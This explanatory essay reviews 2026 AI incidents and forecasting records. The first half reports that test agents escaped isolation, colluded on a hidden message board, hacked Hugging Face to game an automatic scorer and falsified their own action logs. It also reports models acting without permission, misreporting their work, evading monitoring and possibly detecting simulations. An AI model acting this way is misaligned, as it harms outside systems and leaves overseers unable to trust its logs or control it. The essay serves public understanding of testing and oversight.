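In July 2026, testing itself caused harm. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. Some agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. A number of agents found a way to communicate, escaped their isolation, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

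OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from the testing organisation METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in less than a week. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

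The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get a passing mark on tasks that nobody could pass honestly. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. Together they achieved things that the investigators think no single agent of similar ability could have done.

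In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had successfully falsified part of the log of their own actions. The falsifications were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. They still matter for every future test, because testers who rely on a log need to be able to trust it.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted any of this. Researchers had known for years that a system trained to get a high score may cheat, like the game-playing systems that went round in circles for points, but the particular form the cheating took here was less expected. One of the three investigators, who had worked on such risks professionally, titled her account on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and called the attack "a major warning shot".

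OpenAI also had more specific warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were already exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, the behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months before the breach. These were smaller examples of the same behaviour, although warning signs always look clearer afterwards. A rule requiring somebody to stop and investigate would have helped more than better foresight.

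OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was the main cause and that the agents were running with reduced safeguards. Testers often reduce safeguards to measure the model rather than its safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the protections on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, the same model might have done less damage after release than during the test.

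The outside investigation had limits. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but the company could remove non-public information from their report. They stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The evidence about the earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent them.

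Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed other hacking incidents, in tests that the security company Irregular had overseen. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, Irregular's chief executive says his staff had set up the isolation incorrectly and the models had not defeated any safeguards. He says they fixed the fault the same day. An error like that is easier to prevent than agents working together to escape, but the effect on the outside companies whose systems the models entered was probably much the same.

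OpenAI has since changed how it trains and tests its models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training its most capable models with no live connection to the internet, and having teams of its strongest models try to break out so that engineers can find the gaps first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several gaps in an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

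Monitoring worked better in a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an automatic monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run. OpenAI then paused other work with its most capable models until 1 October.

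### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found the model worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

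Pearl thinks the model "mostly just screwed up" and had not developed a new tendency to go rogue. That seems right, and it makes the case more useful as evidence, because testers caught an ordinary fault in an ordinary review before any customer had the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

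The fault seems to have been closely related to an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. Persistence is useful when a program returns an error but dangerous when a person has not given permission, and Jain said it was difficult to get the balance right. A company that tested only how many tasks the model completed would have seen the improvement and missed the fault.

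The precaution caused a fairly short delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an update, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1. Nobody can say how much harm the delay prevented, since GPT-6.1 never reached the public. OpenAI is also the only source for the test results, although a company has little reason to exaggerate faults in its own product.

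The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, that bad behaviour could block a release. But a worrying test result does not always block one. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release in September. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it continued after testers had told it that anything they had not listed was off limits. OpenAI released the model anyway. That was not necessarily a mistake, because the tests had left out the standard safeguards it was released with. The institute also noted that the model may have acted differently because it detected that it was in a simulation. Still, the two decisions show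 how much a release depends on the threshold the company sets.

Three cases can't show how often tests work. The public hears about nearly every serious fault that reaches users, but companies rarely announce the ones they fix before release. GPT-6.1 became news only because OpenAI had to explain a cancelled launch. Testing probably works more often than the famous failures suggest, but nobody outside the companies can calculate how often.

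### Too slow and too fast

Tests examine models that already exist. People preparing laws or defences also need forecasts of future models, and several groups have now made forecasts precise enough to score for accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists and for "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. Their forecasts included AI scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In 2025, the institute found that the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of about 25 percent, and the superforecasters about 10 percent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had expected in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

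The institute's newer panel of experts also underestimated AI progress, even though it knew about the surprises of previous years. It forecast a score of 14 percent for 2026 on one hard coding benchmark, and AI systems reached 33 percent. This is only one benchmark, chosen because it was hard, and a system that scores well on it may not be equally good at paid work. But forecasts of AI abilities have mostly been too low, which is a reason for forecasters to adjust upwards.

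Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years and soon far surpasses people. They expected AI agents to score 85 percent on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best scores in August were about 75 percent. When they graded their measurable predictions, they estimated that real progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. A later grading raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

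A change forecast to take two years would take a little over three at 65 percent of the forecast pace, and two years and eight months at 75 percent. For a government deciding whether to prepare, either error is small compared with expecting the change in 2050. However, the scenario's most dramatic events come in its later stages, when AI speeds up its own development, and accuracy about the early stages is only limited evidence for those events. The forecasters also assessed their own predictions, though they did so publicly and reported that they had predicted too fast a pace.

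### Jobs and elections

Forecasters have a poorer record on what AI will do to society, partly because few of their forecasts are precise enough to score. The best-known exception is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He said people should stop training them because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but by 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton then said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

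Hinton's forecast about the technology was much better than his forecast about the job. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, hospitals need someone to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and doctors order more scans when scans become quicker. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have known all of this in 2016.

A broader check of occupations gave a similar result. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over a decade or two". In 2022 Michael Handel, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, examined occupations that were widely expected to be automated and found no general acceleration in job losses. His data came from before modern chatbots, so they are evidence against the forecasts of the 2010s but little evidence about today's. Many readers also mistook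 Frey and Osborne's figure, an estimate of what machines could do, for a forecast of how many jobs would disappear.

Forecasts about elections are harder to grade. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the worst global risk of the next two years, and many people feared that AI fakes would disrupt that year's elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases in which people had used AI to make political content. Half involved no attempt to deceive voters, and most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. This suggests that the fear was exaggerated for 2024, but it does not measure how many votes changed, and those who raised the alarm had not said how many changed votes would prove them right.

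Amodei made a more testable forecast in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He said only that this could happen, but his figures can be checked when the five years end in May 2030.
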